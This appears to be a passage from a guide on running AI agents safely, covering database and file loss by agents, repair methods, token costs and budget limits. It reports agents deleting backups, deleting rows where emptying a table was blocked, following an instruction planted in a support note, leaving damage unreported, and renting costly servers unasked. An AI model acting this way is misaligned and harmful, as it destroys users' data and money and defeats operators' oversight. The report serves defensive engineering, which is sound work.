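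| Database | Any protected data lost, default settings | Original records lost, default settings | Original records lost, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
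| SQLite | 15.5% | 6.0% | Has no user accounts |

In 215 of the 392 trials with losses under default settings, the agent destroyed only the spare copy. In one task, the agent had to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the copy wasn't listed. In the disk-space task, agents deleted the copy because it was the easiest space to reclaim. An agent can easily mistake a backup for clutter and delete it if the backup is stored beside the live data, within the agent's permissions.

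Cassandra did best because it takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table. These snapshots reversed the damage in 82 of 83 trials across both settings. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes. The researchers tried to recover the data within seconds, so an operator who noticed after 15 minutes would lose more than the reported results suggest.

Restricted accounts worked where they blocked the command that caused the loss, such as Valkey's command to wipe a whole database. They made little difference on PostgreSQL and MySQL, where agents could still delete rows. In a few trials, an agent that wasn't allowed to empty a table deleted rows from it instead. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, ClickHouse and OpenSearch, between a third and a little over half of the losses of original records followed an instruction planted in a support note, so they weren't ordinary mistakes.

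The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. Under default settings, permanent data loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% of trials, depending on the model. In at least a fifth of the trials that caused damage, the agent gave no usable account of it, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting. Staff should therefore compare the data with a backup rather than ask the agent what it changed.

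The study tested no leading models or commercial agents, so its rates are weak evidence about products such as Claude Code. Each database had only about a dozen distinct tasks, repeated with different wording, models and random seeds, so the differences between databases are uncertain. The models completed only 8% to 26% of routine tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey. Valkey's high loss figure partly reflects the test's layout, because 23 of its 57 losses came from wipe commands meant for the test data. MySQL normally keeps a change log, but the researchers cleared it before each trial, so a real server might recover more. They added the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse after seeing their first results.

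### Repairing records without erasing later work

Restoring a whole database returns every record to an earlier state, including those the agent never touched. Suppose the refund agent wrongly marks 300 orders as refunded at 10 am. By the time staff find out at 2 pm, 120 customers have placed new orders. Restoring the database to 9:59 am corrects the 300 records but deletes the 120 new orders, which customers have already paid for.

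PocketOS had this problem when it restored its three-month-old backup. Its newest customers were missing from the restored database, but they still had accounts with the payment service Stripe, which kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

Selective repair changes only the damaged records:

1. Staff restore the backup as a second database and leave the live one running.
2. They use the trace to list the orders the agent changed, and compare the two databases to find any that the trace missed.
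3. If nobody has changed an order since the mistake, a program writes the old value back.
4. If someone has, a person decides which changes to keep. A customer may have corrected the delivery address at noon, for example, and that correction should stay.

Replit lets users browse the data as it stood at an earlier time without changing the live database. But its point-in-time restore replaces the live data, and users can't then return to the newer version.

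Selective repair takes longer and depends on knowing which records are wrong. If the agent has erased everything, or has changed so much that nobody can separate good records from bad, a full restore is the better choice. Staff should first save a copy of the damaged database so they can re-enter the 120 new orders from it. Neither method reverses payments or emails, which need compensating actions.

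### Overwritten and deleted files

Programming agents can also destroy files on a user's own computer. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, from GitHub issues (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and a US government database of software vulnerabilities (11). They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290 and then reviewed its work.

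Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm and 49 a demonstrated attack. Among those 207, the most common damage was overwriting or otherwise corrupting files (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). A recycle bin would not protect against the most common damage, because an overwritten file stays in its folder with the wrong contents.

Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a serious loss than about a file they quickly restored, so the 40% probably overstates how often such damage is permanent.

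Ordinary recovery tools only partly protect against an agent's deletions. Git restores only tracked files, and it keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete. Rolling back a whole file system or database can also discard the user's own recent work.

The staging area in YoloFS avoids this, because discarding the agent's changes leaves the user's own files untouched. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and gives the agent a list of the files that changed, so the agent can return to the state before a harmful command. The snapshots barely slow normal work, because YoloFS copies a file only when the agent changes it.

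Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting program that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, including a deployment script's deletion of the project's source folder, but the user could still reject them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easier to notice than in a real project.

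YoloFS covers files on the computer where the agent runs. It couldn't have held back the request that deleted PocketOS's volume, because that data was on Railway's servers, where only Railway could delay the deletion.

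## What agent runs cost and how budgets limit them

A backup can restore a deleted database but not the money an agent has spent on model calls, paid services or rented servers. Even a successful run can become expensive, because the harness resends the whole history to the model at every step.

### How cost grows with the length of a run

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds up the cost of a task from its model calls and its tool calls:

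cost = Σ (input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens) + Σ tool fees

In a long run, the input tokens grow fastest. Suppose the first model call contains S tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and customer email, and each step adds d tokens of model output and tool results. The second call then has S + d input tokens, the third has S + 2d, and the nth has S + (n − 1)d. Over n steps, the model receives

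total input = nS + d × n(n − 1) / 2

If S is 10,000 and d is 2,000, a run of 50 steps uses 2.95 million input tokens and a run of 100 steps uses 10.9 million. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the input by 3.7, because the second term grows with the square of n.

Nearly all of this input is repeated. The 50th call contains 108,000 tokens, and the model has already processed 106,000 of them. Providers therefore offer caching, which makes input much cheaper when a call begins with the same text as the previous one.

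Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Storing new text in the cache costs extra. In 2025, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. The table uses the five-minute rate, on the assumption that it still applies. It also includes Claude Opus 5.5, which the independent site claudefa.st lists at $4 for input and $0.20 for cache reads.

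| | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All input tokens | 2,950,000 | 10,900,000 |
| Tokens sent for the first time | 108,000 | 208,000 |
| Fable 5.2 without caching | $23.60 | $87.20 |
| Fable 5.2 with caching | $1.65 | $4.22 |
| Opus 5.5 without caching | $11.80 | $43.60 |
| Opus 5.5 with caching | $1.11 | $3.18 |

These figures leave out output tokens. If Fable 5.2 writes 500 tokens at each step, output adds $1 to the shorter run and $2 to the longer one, which is a large share of the bill when caching is on.

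The cache can expire while an agent waits for a person. If a supervisor takes ten minutes to approve a refund at step 50, the harness has to store all 108,000 tokens again, and the input for that step costs $1.08 instead of about $0.04. A one-hour cache avoids this but raises the cost of storing the whole run's new text from $1.08 to $1.73.

Actual costs vary more than the formula suggests. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens drove the cost of programming agents, and that the most expensive runs on a problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest, with a wider spread on expensive problems. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses, even with the same model and review standard. Token use depended only weakly on how hard experts thought a task was, so an operator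 has to measure typical costs before setting a limit.

The refund agent's ordinary cases are cheap. With the same S and d, a five-step case on Fable 5.2 uses 70,000 input tokens and costs about $0.19 with caching. The rare run that doesn't end is a bigger financial risk for a shop using this agent.

### What a shorter context saves

Compaction limits the growth of the input. Suppose the harness compacts the context to 12,000 tokens halfway through the 100-step run. Total input falls from 10.9 million to about 6.1 million tokens, including the call that writes the summary. Without caching, the Fable 5.2 bill drops from $87 to $49. With caching, it drops only from $4.22 to about $3.50, because caching had already made the repeated tokens cheap.

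Even that saving disappears if the agent has to look for the text that was removed. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and reread it. Removing text from the middle of a conversation also stops everything after it from matching the cache, so the provider has to process that part again at the higher price.

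It is usually better to keep tool results small from the start. For example, an order lookup can return only the six fields needed for a refund decision, and the agent can request more of the record if necessary. This keeps the cache valid and the earlier instructions intact.

### How costs run away

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) is the best collection of cases, with 63 confirmed reports of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects. Another 47 entries are mostly requests for missing budget features or developers' admissions that a feature was missing. Khan chose projects whose users had reported trouble with costs or that already offered a spending limit, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often agents overspend. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, but the group sizes are rough because two people who sorted the entries by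 cause agreed only moderately.

An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill before anyone notices. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers one such case from a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. According to *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a financial company had an agent correct errors in its accounts. When the agent came across an empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent tried to force a correction and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which ran up the $50,000 bill and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. The calls cost about $3.30 each on average, so a $500 limit would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, in under a minute.

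Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry failed calls. If the agent, the harness and the tool's own code each try a failing call three times, one failed lookup turns into 27 requests. An operator should therefore allow automatic retries in only one layer.

Extra agents also multiply the cost. If every agent can start three others, a single request can produce 40 agents after three rounds. At 20 steps each, and with the S and d above, they would use 23 million input tokens, which would cost about $186 on Fable 5.2 without caching. Splitting a long job among a few agents can still save money, because each has a shorter history to resend. But the harness has to limit the number of agents.

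A large tool result adds to the cost of every later step. If a search at step 10 of a 50-step run returns 50,000 tokens, the harness sends them to the model 40 times, for a total of 2 million tokens. That adds $16 without caching and about $0.90 with it. In one case from Khan's collection, an image encoded as text overflowed the context 31-fold. In another, a model meant to condense an agent's observations received up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

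An agent that loses context can also get stuck in a loop. Two of Khan's entries describe Claude Code compacting its context repeatedly, and one user reported spending $235 in four days. At least ten similar reports about the product appeared between August and December 2025.

A token limit would not have caught the overspending described by Cross (2026) in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, because the agent spent the money on servers. Its operator had asked it to scan a small network run by hobbyists. In May 2026 it rented five servers with 48 processors each for a job that one server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The agent had no spending limit and did not need approval to rent the servers. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, though AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

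A billing alert would probably have come too late. Wiggers notes in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that cloud billing data can lag about a day behind the spending, so the harness has to keep its own running total of spending.

Agents also waste money in ordinary runs. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) re-ran every intermediate solution that programming agents had produced. They found that the agents often kept revising programs that already passed the tests, partly because they distrusted the tests and invented their own. In unfamiliar languages, the agents also repeatedly wrote programs that didn't compile.

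### Reserving money before each call

A harness can stop a call before it costs anything by comparing the most the call could cost with the remaining budget. For example, if a run has $1.00 left and the agent's next call on Fable 5.2 has 30,000 input tokens and may produce up to 2,000 output tokens, the harness adds the price of the input to the price of all 2,000 output tokens and blocks the call if the total is over $1.00.

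1. The harness calculates the highest possible cost. If nothing is in the cache, storing the input costs $0.30 and the longest output costs $0.08, for a total of $0.38.
2. It compares this with the balance. If the balance were lower than $0.38, it would refuse the call.
3. It subtracts the $0.38 immediately, so that no other call can use the same money. The balance is now $0.62.
4. It sends the call.
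5. It reads the actual usage from the provider's reply. Most of the input was in the cache and the output was short, so the call cost $0.04. The harness returns the other $0.34, and the balance is $0.96.

If the call fails without returning usage data, the harness should count the full $0.38 as spent, because the provider may still charge for it.

The second and third steps have to be a single operation that no other call can interrupt. Khan tested what happens when they aren't. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each made one call that cost 23 units. Each agent checked the balance, made its call and then recorded the cost. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so they all found enough money and went ahead. Together they spent 69 units in each of the 30 trials.

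Using a lock and reserving 31 units per call prevented the overshoot, but only one agent ran because two reservations would have totaled 62 units, more than the budget. The budget could have covered two calls, which would have cost 46 units. Dividing the budget in advance kept all the agents from running, because each got 20 units, less than the 31 it had to reserve. With a budget of 100 units, all three agents ran and spent a total of 69.

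The harness can reduce this waste by making a call wait when another call's reservation is about to be released, and refusing it only if there still isn't enough budget. It can also estimate each call's cost more precisely. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

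Many existing tools limit steps instead of money, or check spending only after each call. In another of Khan's tests, an agent kept retrying a task under a fixed spending limit. Five common set-ups exceeded the limit in all 30 of their trials, while reserving money before each call never did. Three of the five, based on the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited only the number of steps. The other two tracked spending but checked it only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. In a related test across several providers, step limits let spending overshoot by more than ten times the budget, because steps differ so much in price.

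The 30 trials were nearly identical, so they show how each tool works but don't measure how often it fails. In 160 runs that varied more, reserving budget first led to no overshoot and no unnecessary refusals. Khan wrote the software that did best, but reports that a four-line counter did just as well when only one agent was running.

Reserving budget for a call requires a firm upper limit on its output. Some reasoning models produce hidden text that the provider bills for but the caller's output limit doesn't cover. For these models, the operator has to limit reasoning with the provider's own setting. The reserved amount is also only reliable if the provider reports usage correctly and doesn't change its prices during the run.

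### Limits at several levels

One limit can't catch every kind of overspending. The amounts below are examples for the shop.

| Limit | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 output tokens per call | One endless reply | A loop of short calls |
| $2 and 40 steps per run | A loop within one case | A fault that starts thousands of runs |
| $5 per customer per day | One customer's flood of emails | A fault that affects many customers a little |
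| $200 per day for all runs | The total loss | Nothing after $200, but every customer loses the service |

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends limits for each turn of the agent's loop, each task and each day. The harness or a gateway should check these limits before a call, outside the agent's own reasoning. AWS also recommends a separate limit on tool calls, because each one can incur a fee and add text that the model has to process. It advises developers to review the cost before they give an agent an expensive tool or a stronger model. The guidance recommends AWS's own products for most of this and includes no measurements of how well the limits work.

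The action a limit triggers matters as much as its size. A warning at 70% of the budget gives staff a chance to look at the run but doesn't stop it, so a fast loop may use up the other 30% before anyone reads the warning.

AWS recommends slowing the agent during sustained high use, and stopping individual runs outright when they have gone wrong. In the accounting case, slowing the agent to a tenth of its speed would still have let it spend $5,000 an hour. When the queue is full, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends rejecting new tasks openly instead of letting them wait indefinitely, and serving people who are waiting before background jobs.

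The same guide suggests sending simple steps, such as formatting, to a cheaper model. This works best if the operator decides in advance which steps qualify. A cheaper model that takes over halfway through a long case has to process the whole history without the old model's cache, and it may be worse at the cases that cost the most. Steps that move money should stay on the model that the shop tested for them.

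Of these responses, only a hard stop caps the loss, and it must actually halt spending. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, told Fortune that one of his agents had wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*). The agent's prepaid balance charged his card for another $1,000 whenever it ran out, so it did not limit total spending, according to Churchill (2026, *The token wallet that refilled itself*).

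Operators can also stop one tool instead of the whole agent. *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget* (Bertram, 2026) recommends a circuit breaker for each tool, code that blocks further calls after repeated failures. In the accounting case, a breaker on the formatting tool might have ended the loop after a few attempts if the harness had then handed the record to a person.

### Limits on what the agent does

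Issuing a refund takes a few cents' worth of tokens, so a $2 limit on model calls does little to protect the shop's money. The shop also needs a limit on refunds. If the agent may issue at most 20 refunds an hour without approval, and none above $100, the shop can lose at most 20 × $100 = $2,000 an hour to unapproved refunds.

The harness has to count refunds over the last 60 minutes instead of restarting the count each hour. If the count went back to zero at 3 pm, the agent could issue 20 refunds at 2:59 and another 20 at 3:01, and the shop could lose $4,000 in a few minutes. The harness should also reserve a place under the limit for each refund before sending it, just as it reserves money for a model call, so that several copies of the agent can't each issue the twentieth refund.

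This cap would have stopped the refunds after 20 minutes, halving the $1,600 loss from the agent that issued one wrong $40 refund a minute. Reaching the cap would itself have alerted the staff.

An hourly cap still allows a loss of $48,000 in a day if nobody responds, so the shop should also set a daily cap and base both caps on its refund records. If its busiest normal hour has 12 refunds, an hourly cap of 20 allows for an unusually busy hour. But a faulty batch of coffee machines could produce 60 valid claims in an hour, so the 21st refund should go to a person, who can approve it or raise the cap for the afternoon. In the meantime, the agent shouldn't tell the customer that the claim has failed.

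A limit has to be set in a unit that measures the harm it is meant to prevent. For deletions, the harness should count records instead of commands, because one command can delete thousands of records. For rented servers, it can multiply the hourly price by the longest time they may run, and hold the request if the result is above the limit. In the DN42 case, that check could have kept the servers from starting.

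### Stopping cleanly at a limit

Cutting off a run at an arbitrary step can do more damage than the extra tokens would have cost. If a refund agent reaches its budget limit just after paying, the customer gets money without an explanation, and someone may see the case still open and pay again.

Some frameworks don't handle runs that exceed their maximum number of turns. Khan quotes a developer of OpenAI's Agents SDK as saying of this case, "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

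For a clean stop, the harness has to keep some money back. Suppose the shop's run limit is $2.00 and the harness sets aside $0.50 of it. That covers two more calls on Fable 5.2 with a 20,000-token context and 1,000 output tokens each, even if nothing is in the cache. When the next ordinary call would use the reserve, the harness does the following:

1. It removes the tools that start new work, such as booking a courier or issuing another refund, but lets a payment already under way finish.
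2. It tells the model that the run is ending and asks for the facts that staff will need to finish the case.
3. It completes or compensates for half-finished actions according to rules that a developer has written in advance. This uses no model calls, so it works even if the estimate was wrong and the money is gone.
4. It sends the customer a standard email saying that a member of staff will reply.
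5. It marks the case as stopped at its limit and adds it to the staff's list of unfinished cases.

A new run on the same case should count what earlier runs spent toward its limit. Otherwise, a scheduler that runs an unfinished case ten times can spend $20 under a $2 limit, and each run may fail at the same step. Only a person should be able to raise the limit, so the model must have no tool for doing so.

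The controls should not depend on the run's budget. If the model check on refunds is billed to the same $2, an agent that has spent it all might skip the check or leave a refund half-approved. The shop can pay for checks from a separate account or include their cost in the amount reserved for the action.

### Agents that know their budget

A harness can also tell the model how much of its budget is left, in the hope that it will plan accordingly, but models haven't always done this well. *BudgetThinker* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems with a limit on reasoning length. The original model, without special training, followed the limit poorly. A model trained to shorten its reasoning stopped well before the limit, which can hurt performance on hard problems. The paper's method inserts reminders of the remaining tokens as the model writes and trains the model to use them. The resulting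 model used nearly all of its allowance without significant overruns, but on one set of competition problems it was about as accurate as the methods it was compared with.

An agent's budget is harder to plan because the next tool result may change the task. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to work within whatever limit they receive. After each step, the agent is told how many tokens it has used and how many remain, and it must state how many it will use in the next step before starting it. It is also told to combine independent requests into one step. The budget counts only the agent's own output, not the task description or tool results. This simplifies training, but an agent could stay within this budget and still run up a large bill for input.

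*BAGEN* (2026) asks an agent partway through a task whether it can finish within a limit on total input and output tokens. If the agent predicts that it can, it gives a range for how many more tokens it needs. Otherwise, it answers "impossible". If these answers were reliable, the harness could end a hopeless run at step 5 and save the cost of 40 more steps.

The answers may not be reliable enough to act on alone, since the Claude model that Zhao and colleagues tested missed most of the unrecoverable runs. The shop could send a case to staff early when the agent answers "impossible", but it still needs the hard limit for runs in which the agent remains confident.

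Stopping early is easier when the work has succeeded. Once the payment service has confirmed the refund and the mail server has accepted the email, code can check both against the task contract and end the run. This prevents the kind of spending Wu and colleagues found when agents kept changing programs that already worked.

### When a cap costs more than it saves

Spending more on an agent run doesn't reliably make it succeed. The studies in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate cost and that failed attempts cost more than successful ones. Hard problems could explain some of this, since they take longer and fail more often. But *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* also found that using more tokens did not lead to higher success rates. A cap set somewhat above the usual cost of a successful run should therefore stop few runs that would have succeeded.

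A budget cap that is set too low can ruin work that was going well. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their abilities into a cheap program that could handle a task at scale, and ended each run when its budget ran out. On one classification task, Claude Opus 5's programs averaged 0.713 on a scale where 0.5 is usually chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers let the runs continue past the budget, the average rose to 0.929, higher than the model scored by doing the task directly.

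Most of the shortfall in that experiment had causes other than the budget cutoff. In 48 of the 60 original runs, the agent's program did clearly worse than the underlying model, and most agents' programs still fell short of it without the cutoff. Some agents delivered poor programs without ever running out of money. An operator who finds that many failed runs reached the budget limit should read a few traces before raising it.

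At the limit, it is worth continuing if

chance of finishing × value of finishing > expected further cost

The difficulty is that the chance differs from run to run. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily cases reach $1. Forty of them would finish by themselves after another $0.50 on average, and always before $3. The other ten are stuck in loops and will spend whatever they can. A case that the agent doesn't finish costs $6 of staff time. The table compares the daily cost of these 50 cases after the first dollar:

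| Cap per run | 40 slow cases | 10 stuck cases | Staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0 | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| $3 | $20 | $20 | $60 | $100 |
| $30 | $20 | $290 | $60 | $370 |

The $1 cap costs three times as much as the $3 cap, because staff have to finish 40 cases that the agent was about to complete. The $30 cap is worse than either, because the shop pays for long loops and the agent finishes no extra cases. These numbers are invented, but the shop can get its own by letting a small random share of runs continue past the cap and recording how many finish. The limits on refunds should stay in force during the experiment, so that it risks only tokens and not customers' payments.
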